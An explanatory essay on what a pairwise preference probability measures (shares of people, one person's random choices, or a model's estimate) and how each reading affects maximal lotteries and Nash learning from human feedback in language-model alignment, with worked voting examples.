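# What a preference probability measures: shares of people, one person's random choices, or a model's estimate, and what each means for maximal lotteries

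## Preference probabilities, margins and maximal lotteries

A preference probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliably one option beats another in a head-to-head comparison. Developers of AI language models use these numbers to train and rank their systems, because people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. Voting theorists have used such numbers for much longer, as the fraction of voters who rank one candidate above another. A maximal lottery is a voting rule that takes these numbers for every pair of options and returns a probability distribution over the options. AI researchers have recently adopted the rule, along with guarantees that voting theorists proved for electorates. How useful those guarantees are for a language model depends on what a number such as 0.55 measures, which can be quite different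 things in different situations.

### From comparisons to margins

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it, a and b, and picks the better one. Sometimes the annotator ranks more than two answers and the developers split the ranking into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field. Each comparison is recorded as a win for a or for b, and P(a≻b) is the probability that a wins.

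One way to turn records into probabilities is to count wins. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* with votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard of language models. If one model won 55 of its 100 comparisons with another, its win rate is 0.55. Counting needs many votes on each pair. A leaderboard can collect them because its list of models is limited, but in training, a language model can produce endless different answers, and annotators see hardly any of them. Developers therefore fit a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, fit theirs to labels of 1 (the annotator chose the first answer) and 0 (the annotator chose the second). Once trained, the preference model gives a P(a≻b) for any two answers,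 including pairs that nobody has compared.

The voting rule works on margins. The margin of a over b is

M(a,b) = P(a≻b) − P(b≻a),

which equals 2P(a≻b) − 1 when there are no ties, so a preference probability of 0.55 is a margin of 0.1. People who are indifferent drop out of this difference. They also drop out, on average, if the form makes them choose and they toss a coin, because their votes then split evenly. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, rely on this to argue that forced choices still lead to the right lottery, provided that the order of the two answers on the screen is random.

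The margin matrix is a table of the margins with one row and one column per answer. Its diagonal entries are zero, and M(b,a) is always −M(a,b). Khalaf and colleagues also enter a zero for any pair that was never compared, so in their matrix such a pair looks the same as one on which the voters split evenly.

### The game behind the lottery

The matrix can be treated as a game in which two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice. If the first names x and the second names y, the first receives M(x,y) from the second, or pays the second if the margin is negative. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both pick from the same list under mirrored payoffs. The players may also randomize. If the first draws from a distribution p and the second from a distribution q, the first player's expected payoff is the sum of p(x)·q(y)·M(x,y)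 over all pairs x, y.

A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which this expected payoff is at least zero against every opposing distribution q. In terms of win rates, an answer drawn from p wins at least half the time against an answer drawn from any other distribution. Checking p against each single answer is enough, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against the answers in it.

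As Brandl (2016) points out in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, the players' positions are interchangeable, so the value of the game, the most that either player can guarantee, must be zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, some p guarantees this value, so a maximal lottery always exists. Linear programming can find it, and it is unique except in special cases, mostly involving ties.

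### When one answer beats all the others

Voting theorists call an answer w a Condorcet winner if it has a positive margin against every other answer. When one exists, putting all the probability on w is a maximal lottery, because a player who always names w never loses. It is the only maximal lottery. If a lottery p gives some probability to other answers, an opponent can name w every time. The payoff to p is then zero when it draws w and negative when it draws anything else, so its average payoff is negative and p is not maximal.

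That argument does not depend on the size of the winning margins. With two answers and P(a≻b) = 0.55, the maximal lottery returns a every time, as it would at 0.99. At 0.45 it returns b every time, and at exactly 0.5 every distribution over the two is maximal. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, contrast this jump with random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. In the first example, random dictatorship would return a with probability 0.55. A maximal lottery does not reproduce the split in opinion this way, though the word "lottery" may suggest that it does.

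### The three-answer cycle

A maximal lottery mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl shows that a unique maximal lottery spreads its probability over an odd number of answers, so the smallest mixture has three. With three answers, mixing requires a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. A group can produce a cycle even if each member ranks the answers consistently. The three margins in the cycle are m_ab, m_bc and m_ca, all positive.

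The lottery p must give all three answers positive probability. Its payoff against b is p(a)·m_ab − p(c)·m_bc. If p(a) were zero, this payoff would be negative unless p(c) were also zero. But then all the probability would be on b, which loses to a. The same argument applies around the cycle, so p(b) and p(c) cannot be zero either.

Next, the payoff of p against each answer must be exactly zero. Against itself, p earns zero on average, since every gain has a matching loss. That zero is a weighted average of the payoffs against a, b and c. None of the three is negative and each carries some weight, so each must be zero. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) use the same condition in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, where the three-answer cycle appears as rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. Written out:

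- against a: p(c)·m_ca = p(b)·m_ab
- against b: p(a)·m_ab = p(c)·m_bc
- against c: p(b)·m_bc = p(a)·m_ca

The weights that satisfy all three equations are

p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = m_bc : m_ca : m_ab.

Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, a's weight grows with m_bc because only c beats a, and when m_bc is large, an opponent who names c to beat a risks a large loss to b. Halving all three margins leaves the lottery unchanged, because only their ratios matter.

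Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, gives a case with five voters. Two rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. Three of the five put a above b, four put b above c, and three put c above a. As fractions of the electorate, the margins are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| **b** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **c** | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

So m_ab = 0.2, m_bc = 0.6 and m_ca = 0.2. The formula gives weights in the ratio 0.6 : 0.2 : 0.2, or 3/5 for a and 1/5 each for b and c. Against b, for instance, the lottery gains 3/5 × 0.2 from drawing a and loses 1/5 × 0.6 from drawing c, so its expected margin is zero.

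In a cycle, then, the maximal lottery depends on the sizes of the margins, and it can change sharply when a small margin changes sign. Khalaf and colleagues imagine two groups of users who compare three models. Among the English speakers, model 1 beats both others and model 2 beats model 3. The Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that model 3 beats model 1, which creates a cycle. Within each group, every margin is 0.6. If English speakers make up 40% of the pool, model 3 still beats model 1, by 0.12, and the formula gives models 1 and 3 about 45% each and model 2 the remaining 9%. Raising the English speakers' share to 60% moves P(1≻3) only from 0.44 to 0.56, but model 1 then beats model 3 by 0.12, which makes it a Condorcet winner and gives it all the probability.

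### Origins, and the link to training

The mathematician Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965. Peter Fishburn independently developed it in detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984), as a way to pick a winner from paired-comparison ballots. Kreweras used only the signs of the margins, whereas Fishburn allowed a whole family of ways to weigh large majorities against small ones. For the five voters above, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker compute in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* that using only the signs would give each alternative a probability of 1/3, instead of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Work on language models generally uses the margins themselves, and "maximal lottery" has that meaning from here on.

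Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a language model toward a policy (a distribution over answers to each prompt) that no other policy beats according to the preference model. For a fixed prompt with finitely many answers, and without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, that policy is the maximal lottery. The NLHF game differs from the maximal lottery game only in using P(a≻b) = 1/2 + M(a,b)/2 as the payoff instead of the margin M(a,b), and this rescaling leaves the best strategies unchanged.

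Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who prove the equivalence, also tested it on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, by asking it for a favourite colour. In one simulated population, two in five people ranked the colours red, green, blue and the other three ranked them blue, red, green, which makes blue the Condorcet winner. After training with a method from the NLHF family, the model almost always answered blue. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores each answer separately and trains the model toward high scores, led it to answer red. In a second population, whose preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model trained with the NLHF method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with the standard method gave only a single colour.

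### One number, five sources

Every simulated person in that experiment had a fixed ranking, so each preference probability was a share of people by construction. With real annotators, this is not guaranteed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a central difficulty for their approach is deciding what it means for an individual to prefer a to b.

The paper that introduced NLHF already contains this ambiguity. Munos and colleagues suggest reading P(a≻b) as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers a. But their example has three types of people, each with a definite preference on one pair of answers and a probability of 1/2 of preferring either answer in the other two pairs. When the types are equally common, one answer beats another with probability 2/3, because one third of the population always prefers it and the remaining two thirds prefer it half the time.

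Take a single number, then, P(a≻b) = 0.55, and consider where it might have come from.

- **(A)** Of 100 people, 55 firmly prefer a and 45 firmly prefer b.
- **(B)** All 100 people are alike. Each chooses a on 55% of the occasions on which the pair comes up, and b on the rest.
- **(C)** All 100 prefer a, but each reports the opposite 45% of the time, perhaps from haste or misreading.
- **(D)** Ten people firmly prefer a. The other 90 answer at random, which adds 45 votes for a on average.
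- **(E)** Nobody has compared the two answers. A preference model whose training data held no similar pair outputs 0.55.

Returning a overrules 45 people in case (A) and nobody in case (C), and in case (D) 90 of the 100 people may not care. It may be impossible to tell from the records which case holds. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The margin is 0.1 in all five cases, so they all give the same lottery. With only a and b on offer, a receives all the probability, and in a cycle with a third answer, 0.1 enters the formula as m_ab.

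## The view that a preference probability is a share of people

Most authors who write P(a≻b) have something like case (A) in mind, where 55 people in 100 firmly prefer a to b. The "randomly chosen human" of Munos and colleagues fits this reading, as does the randomly drawn annotator in the definition Halpern and colleagues use. Brandl and colleagues define a margin as "the fraction of voters who prefer x to y" minus the fraction with the opposite preference. All the randomness in these definitions comes from picking the person, who would give the same answer if asked again.

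This view has several advantages. A developer who acts on a preference probability knows what fraction of people got the answer they preferred. The view also explains cycles without assuming that any one person's preferences are cyclic. And voting theorists proved their results for shares of voters, so those results apply unchanged.

On this view, if a randomly chosen person compares an answer drawn from the maximal lottery with one drawn from any rival distribution, they prefer the first with probability at least one half, counting a tie as half a win. In Brandt's five-voter example, the lottery puts 3/5 on a and 1/5 each on b and c. If the rival always returns c, two voters in five prefer the lottery's answer when it is a, four in five prefer it when it is b, and there is a tie when it is c. The average is 3/5 × 0.4 + 1/5 × 0.8 + 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so c only breaks even with the lottery,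 although it beats a, the answer the lottery returns most often.

That average runs over people as well as draws, so it guarantees nothing for any particular person. For example, the one voter who ranks c first never prefers the lottery's answer to c.

### What the guarantees promise

Condorcet consistency means that a Condorcet winner receives all the probability, even if few people rank it first. Suppose 40 people rank three answers in the order a, w, b, 35 rank them b, w, a, and 25 rank them w, a, b. Then w beats a by 60 to 40 and b by 65 to 35, so the maximal lottery always returns w, although only a quarter of the people put it first.

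Under population consistency, if a developer collects comparisons in two countries and the same lottery is maximal in both, it is still maximal after the developer pools the people. The pooled margin matrix is the average of the two countries' matrices, weighted by the number of people in each. A lottery with a nonnegative expected margin against every rival in both countries therefore has one in the pool. Brandl and colleagues see population consistency as protection against a planner who tries to change the result by dividing up the electorate.

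However, the lottery may no longer be the only maximal one. Suppose three people hold the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Their only maximal lottery gives each answer 1/3. Three other people with the reverse rankings have the same lottery. When the two groups are combined, every pair of answers splits three to three, so every lottery is maximal. If two groups have different lotteries, as the English and Spanish speakers imagined by Khalaf and colleagues do, population consistency does not constrain the pooled result.

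Composition consistency concerns near-copies of an answer. A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, and a rule that favoured answers with many phrasings would be easy to game. Voting theorists call answers clones if they are next to each other in everyone's ranking, in any order. Composition consistency requires that adding clones of a does not change the probabilities of b and c, and that the clones divide a's probability as they would if they were the only options. In Brandt's example, suppose someone adds a paraphrase a′ and three of the five voters prefer the original. Then a keeps its 3/5 and a′ gets nothing. If there were three versions of a that beat each other in an evenly balanced cycle, each would get 1/5.

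Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for exact clones, but an approximate clone can change the lottery however close the approximation is. Suppose a beats b by 51% to 49%, so that a receives all the probability. If we add a paraphrase a′ that loses to b by 49% to 51% but beats a by 60% to 40%, the three answers form a cycle with margins of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.2, and the formula for cycles gives b about 83%. b still gets about 83% if all three margins shrink by a factor of ten or a thousand.

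The last guarantee is efficiency. If everybody prefers a to b, then b has probability zero. Anyone who prefers b to a third answer c must also prefer a to c, so a's margin against c is at least as large as b's. If a lottery sometimes returns b, moving b's probability to a therefore produces a new lottery that does no worse against any answer and strictly better against a and b. The new lottery beats the old one, so the old one was not maximal.

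This argument works only if each person's preferences are consistent. If the only voter preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, the maximal lottery would give each option a probability of 1/3, so b could be chosen even though the voter prefers a to b. Brandl and colleagues note that population consistency and composition consistency still hold for such voters.

### The axioms that single out the rule

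Brandl and colleagues proved that, given some background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population consistency and composition consistency. Other rules satisfy only one of the two. Random dictatorship, for example, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. Cubing every margin before solving the game gives a rule that still handles clones properly but is not population-consistent. The cube of an average need not equal the average of the cubes, so a lottery that this rule selects for each of two groups may not be selected when the groups are combined. No rule that returns only a set of winners, without probabilities, can satisfy both axioms.

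Their original proof worked with fractions of an electorate. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, proved the result for finite numbers of individual voters, the usual setting in voting theory. Besides the two axioms and the requirement that the selected lotteries form a convex set, they impose four conditions:

- Copying the whole electorate several times must not change the outcome.
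- With one voter and two options, the rule must not settle on the option that the voter likes less.
- If adding a fixed group to ever more copies of an electorate always leaves one lottery as the only choice, that lottery must be among the choices for the electorate alone.
- Whenever several lotteries qualify, there must be some single voter whose arrival would leave only one.

They also give a second characterization, which requires that clones not affect the other answers but does not restrict how the rule divides probability among the clones. Instead, the rule must include any answer that no majority opposes and satisfy a technical condition about rational probabilities.

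The uniqueness theorem assumes infinitely many possible options, even though each vote concerns only finitely many. A language model with a cap on answer length has a huge but finite number of possible answers. For finite sets of possible options, Brandl and Brandt construct other rules that meet all the conditions, though they report that any such rule must still return approximately maximal lotteries. The cap therefore weakens only the claim to uniqueness, and maximal lotteries keep their properties.

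All of these axioms start from a profile, a count of how many people hold each ranking. The margins summarize the profile but omit some of its information. For instance, two answers can have identical margins against everything else without being neighbours in each person's ranking, so the margin matrix alone is not enough to identify clones in this sense. Someone who picks a on some days and b on others has no single place in the count, which leaves open whether the guarantees hold when people choose randomly.

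### Maximal lotteries for a simulated society

Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply the share reading to language models. In their main theorem, P(a≻b) is the probability that a person drawn uniformly from society prefers a to b, and P(a∼b) is the probability that this person is indifferent. If a policy receives a payoff of P(a≻b) + ½P(a∼b) when it returns a and its opponent returns b, then the policy with the best worst-case payoff is the maximal lottery for that society. The shares of people who prefer a, prefer b or are indifferent add up to one, so this payoff equals 1/2 + M(a,b)/2, the same rescaled margin as in NLHF.

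Their colour experiments with Gemma 2 2B follow the theorem closely. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours at random, drawing a person, and recording which colour that person ranked higher. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons for the standard method. For NLHF, they used the vote shares in the dataset directly instead of a preference model.

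The standard method behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every comparison it wins. This is why it produced red in the population whose Condorcet winner was blue. For every five people, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed green. With only red and blue left, both methods chose blue, so the presence of green had shifted the standard method toward red, even though no one in this population ranks green first. Everyone ranks green right after red, which makes it what voting theorists call a clone of red. The experiment therefore directly tests clone consistency, and the NLHF method passed. In the evenly balanced cycle, the standard method settled on a single colour, though nothing in the data favoured it.

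The simulated people never contradict themselves, so only sampling can distort the shares. This distortion is small because there are about 680 comparisons per pair of colours. If the true share is 0.6, the estimate falls within about 0.04 of it in 95% of datasets. The experiments therefore show that the training method can find the right lottery when preference probabilities measure shares of people and the estimated shares are nearly correct. They do not test either of the other readings.

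Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave open what an individual preference is, and they ask whether showing people pairs of sentences is a realistic way to find out. They suggest that microeconomics, which has long dealt with such problems, may help. They also point out that a preference can depend on context, since a reply that works in a comedy show may be out of place in a professional setting.

### How often consistent people produce cycles

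If everyone has a consistent ranking, a maximal lottery mixes answers only because majorities conflict. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often such conflicts occur. They assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of the n responses to a prompt, and define the aggregate preference as the expected fraction of individuals who prefer one response to another. A majority prefers the first response when this fraction exceeds one half. They exclude individuals with cyclic preferences because, they argue, nobody could align a model with even one such person.

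Cycles matter here because a reward model gives each response a single score. If there are no ties, Liu and colleagues prove, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. With three responses there are six possible rankings. They drew the proportions of people holding each one at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. More responses make cycles far more likely. If at least three labelers each draw a ranking uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

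1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches one exponentially fast. A similar bound holds when some responses are better than others. For that case they use the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and a labeler fills the ranking from the top down, choosing each time among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds.

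A maximal lottery can put all its probability on one response even when other responses form a cycle. In one example, three responses beat each other in a circle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% support and receives all the probability. The lottery mixes only if there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other, and Liu and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient when there are no ties. With m labelers and n responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labelers and close to 1/n for a large panel.

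Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences, because with many possible responses it will almost always mix. This conclusion needs care, because a large minority is not enough to make the lottery mix. If 51% of people all favour the same answer, the lottery always picks it, even if the other 49% all prefer a different one.

The second reason is that the theorems concern majorities within a panel of m labelers, where m stays fixed as n grows. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks a response of weight λ above one of weight λ′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′). So in an unlimited population the heavier response wins every pair, and a response heavier than all the rest is the Condorcet winner. The cycles appear because the panel is a small sample, and with enough responses some rival will happen to beat the best one among those few labelers. Someone who wants to know the shares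 in society at large would regard such cycles as sampling error.

Evidence from elections suggests that real electorates usually have a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles might occur but are probably not widespread. They also report simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of simulations with three options and 59% with fifty. Language models have many more possible answers than elections have candidates, and often fewer judges per prompt, so cycles could well be more common. Estimating how much more common would require data on actual preferences rather than an assumption that rankings are random.

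Even when there is no Condorcet winner, there is always a smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that the lottery draws only from this group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize the French Revolution. There may be no single summary that beats all others, but there may be a set of good ones that each beat every summary outside the set, and any of them would be acceptable.

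### What the data must look like

A measured number is a share in this sense only if each person has a settled preference on each pair and counts once. Many datasets count comparisons instead, which is equivalent only if everyone contributes equally. Suppose nine annotators prefer b and label the pair once each, while a tenth prefers a and labels it eleven times. Then a wins 11 of 20 comparisons, a rate of 0.55, although nine in ten people prefer b. Weighting each annotator's labels to add up to one vote would fix this, if the dataset records who gave each label.

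The shares for all pairs must also come from the same population. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the three shares can't add up to more than 2. If different groups judge different pairs, the sum can reach 3, because one group might unanimously prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. No electorate of people with consistent rankings could produce the resulting matrix, though a maximal lottery still exists for it.

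Finally, the annotators must resemble the people the developer wants to represent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample could align a model with the wrong values. Khalaf and colleagues show how much the mix of people can matter by grouping votes from the LMArena leaderboard by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models on which the language groups disagreed most, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. Yet the maximal lottery for the pooled votes gave all its probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with some groups than with others.

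They propose a "robust lottery", which maximizes the worst result over a range of possible mixes of groups. On the same data, with every mix allowed, it spread its probability over four models and raised the win rate in the worst-off group. However, robust lotteries are not population-consistent when there are three or more options. A developer who does not know the right mix of people therefore has to choose between protection against a bad guess and population-consistency, one of the axioms used to justify maximal lotteries.

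### Choices and preferences

A more basic objection is that annotators never report preferences. The dataset records only which of two answers they click on, and they click on one even when they have no preference or have not read either answer to the end.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues offer a partial reply in a corollary about indifferent people who toss a coin. If 40 people in 100 prefer a, 30 prefer b and 30 are indifferent, forced choices split 55 to 45 on average, so the margin is 0.1 whether or not the indifferent people have to choose.

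The reply depends on the coin being fair. People may tend to pick whichever answer they see first. If that were always a, all 30 indifferent people might choose it, and the split would be 70 to 30. Showing the answers in random order removes this bias, but not a bias toward some feature of the answer itself. If the indifferent people all pick the longer answer, and that is b, then b wins by 60 to 40 even though more people prefer a. The corollary also doesn't cover people who have a preference but sometimes report the opposite, since their errors are not fair coin flips.

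## The view that a preference probability describes one person's random choices

Psychologists use the same notation, P(a≻b), for the probability that a single person picks a when offered a and b. A value of 0.55 means that the person picks a on about 55 occasions in 100, as in case (B). In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) write that economists who estimate demand interpret the number as the proportion of consumers who prefer one product to another, while psychologists and experimental economists interpret it as variability in an individual's choices.

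In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) built probabilities into the theory of preference to account for the way people often choose differently when they face the same options twice, even if nothing relevant seems to have changed. They said a person "stochastically prefers" a to b if P(a≻b) is above 1/2 but below 1, is "stochastically indifferent" if it is exactly 1/2, and "absolutely" prefers a if they choose it every time. The alternatives they listed were to call every deviation a mistake, to deny that the two situations were really the same, or to treat every inconsistency as indifference, which they thought would make people indifferent about nearly everything.

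### Mistakes and changing preferences

One person can reach 0.55 in two different ways. The person may always prefer a but report b by mistake 45% of the time, as in case (C). Or the person's preference may change, so that they prefer b on 45% of occasions and report it correctly.

Economists usually trace the idea of a changing preference to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). In their model, a person has a set of rankings in mind and draws one at random for each comparison. Lin (2026) explains in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the same mathematics describes a population in which each person has a fixed ranking. Each ranking's probability is then the share of people who hold it, instead of how often one person draws it.

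*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of Jim, a doctoral student who meets his advisor on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Each time, he offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught, so she ranks them A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Jim concludes that her preferences are cyclic, although she has never made a mistake or held a cyclic preference.

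*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, defends the true-and-error model, which allows for errors in a person's responses. In this model, a person's true preferences stay fixed throughout a block of questions, but each response has an independent probability e, below 1/2, of contradicting the true preference. This probability, the flip rate, may differ from pair to pair, and the true preferences may change between blocks. If the same pair appears twice in a block, the person gives two different responses with probability 2e(1 − e), because one response must be an error and the other correct, in either order.

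The two explanations can predict the same rate of disagreement between two responses on a single pair. If the person always prefers a and has a flip rate of 0.45, two responses disagree with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. The probability is the same if the person never errs but draws a new preference for each response, with a 55% chance of preferring a. The predictions differ when each preference lasts for a while. For example, someone who prefers a on 55% of days and never errs will give the same response all day.

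Regenwetter and colleagues consider the pure-error explanation reasonable for highly consistent people. But participants in experiments often choose one option close to half the time, and explaining this by error alone would take error rates approaching 50%, which they find unsatisfying. By that standard, case (C) is hard to believe unless the annotators barely read the options. Birnbaum, however, argues that independent errors fit the available data better than a new ranking drawn for every choice.

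### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

A person who chooses randomly can still be consistent in a looser sense. Suppose P(a≻b) and P(b≻c) are both at least 1/2. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(a≻c) to be at least 1/2 too. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(a≻c) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. If P(a≻b) = 0.6 and P(b≻c) = 0.8, then P(a≻c) must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition and at least 0.8 under the strong one.

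Someone with a fixed ranking and flip rates below 1/2 always satisfies the weak condition, since the more frequent choice on each pair matches the ranking. Jim's advisor violates it. Reading the size of a preference from the probability requires strong transitivity. Davidson and Marschak looked for a utility function such that a higher choice probability always means a larger difference in utility. They showed that, for three options, such a function exists exactly when strong transitivity holds.

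The best-known model of this kind is logistic:

P(a≻b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here u(a) and u(b) are the person's utilities for the two answers, and the positive number β measures how sharply the person's choices respond to a difference between those utilities. For a utility difference of 1, a β of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55 and a β of 2 gives 0.88. When β is close to zero, the person chooses almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the answer with the higher utility. We can't work out β and the size of the utilities separately from the choices alone, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A probability of 0.55 could therefore come from a person who judges a small difference carefully (a high β) or a large one carelessly (a low β).

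This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to one person. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a general axiom about choice in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. According to a Decision Science News profile of Luce, the axiom implies that each option has a positive strength and that the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. For two options a and b with strengths e^(βu(a)) and e^(βu(b)), that ratio is the logistic formula.

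The logistic model always satisfies strong transitivity. If a has at least as much utility as b, and b at least as much as c, then a is chosen over c at least as often as a is chosen over b or b over c, because the utility gap is at least as large. Real choices often violate this condition. In an experiment from 1969 that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. A third was slightly larger. They picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other. Under the logistic formula, two rectangles that tie have the same utility, so these two percentages should have been equal.

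To fix this, He and Natenzon divide the utility difference by a distance between the options, which is larger for options that are harder to compare. In the logistic version, β becomes one over this distance, so it varies from pair to pair. To fit the rectangles, the distance for the dissimilar pair would need to be about two and a half times that for the similar pair. Something similar seems likely for written answers. A reader can easily choose between two drafts that differ by one corrected mistake, but may struggle to choose between either draft and an essay that takes another approach.

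### The maximal lottery for one person

If weak transitivity holds and there are no exact ties, violations of strong transitivity make no difference to the maximal lottery. The person's more frequent choices then rank the answers in a single order. The top answer is a Condorcet winner and receives all the probability, even if the person chooses it over each other answer only 51% of the time.

In the logistic model, the top answer is the one with the highest utility, whatever the value of β, so a careful reader and a careless one with the same utilities get the same lottery. The lottery also stays the same if β varies between pairs, as in He and Natenzon's version, because the answer with the higher utility still wins each pair.

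If a margin of 51 to 49 for a describes shares of people, always returning a goes against the preferences of 49 people in 100. If it describes one person's random choices, nobody else loses, but that person gets an answer they would have passed over 49 times in 100. If those 49 choices were mistakes, always returning a serves the person better than their own choices do.

Without exact ties, the lottery can mix answers for one person only if that person's majority choices form a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles. He defined a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time in repeated choices. His five gambles ran from a, which paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, to e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. Participants saw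 the prizes as numbers but the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to do this. They compared each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. This is how often the first student chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column:

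| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **b** | 0.25 | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| **c** | 0.30 | 0.15 | – | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **d** | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | 0.85 |
| **e** | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | – |

Every gamble loses to two others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Solving the game for these numbers gives a maximal lottery with about 32% on a, 32% on d, 12% each on b and c, and 11% on e, so one person's choices can produce a maximal lottery that includes every gamble.

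This student may not really have had cyclic majorities, since d beat a by only 11 choices to 9. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a 1985 reanalysis in which Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak transitivity was significant. A developer who computed a lottery from 20 choices per pair might therefore randomize for someone who has a favourite.

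### Treating occasions as voters

If the variation is in a person's preferences and not in how they report them, there is a good case for keeping the vocabulary of voting. When the person's choices can be generated by drawing a new ranking each time, each occasion can count as a voter. Jim's advisor, for example, counts as three voters, one each for Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The theorems about maximal lotteries concern counts of rankings, so their proofs hold whether the rankings belong to different people or to one person at different times.

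The guarantees then apply to occasions instead of people. For example, on a randomly picked occasion, the person chooses the lottery's answer over one drawn from any rival distribution with probability at least one half, counting a tie as half a win. If a lottery is maximal for both the person's morning choices and their evening choices, it is also maximal for the two sets of choices combined.

For three answers and forced choices, a simple condition determines whether such an electorate exists:

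1 ≤ P(a≻b) + P(b≻c) + P(c≻a) ≤ 2.

The same upper limit applies to shares of people with consistent rankings, and the lower limit is the same rule applied to the reverse cycle. Conversely, whenever the sum is in this range, some mixture of rankings produces the three probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues note that checking every set of three is also enough for four or five options, but not for more, so a developer with hundreds of candidate answers would need to check further conditions.

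Jim's advisor passes the test because her three probabilities are 2/3 each and add up to exactly 2. Her maximal lottery gives each place a probability of 1/3.

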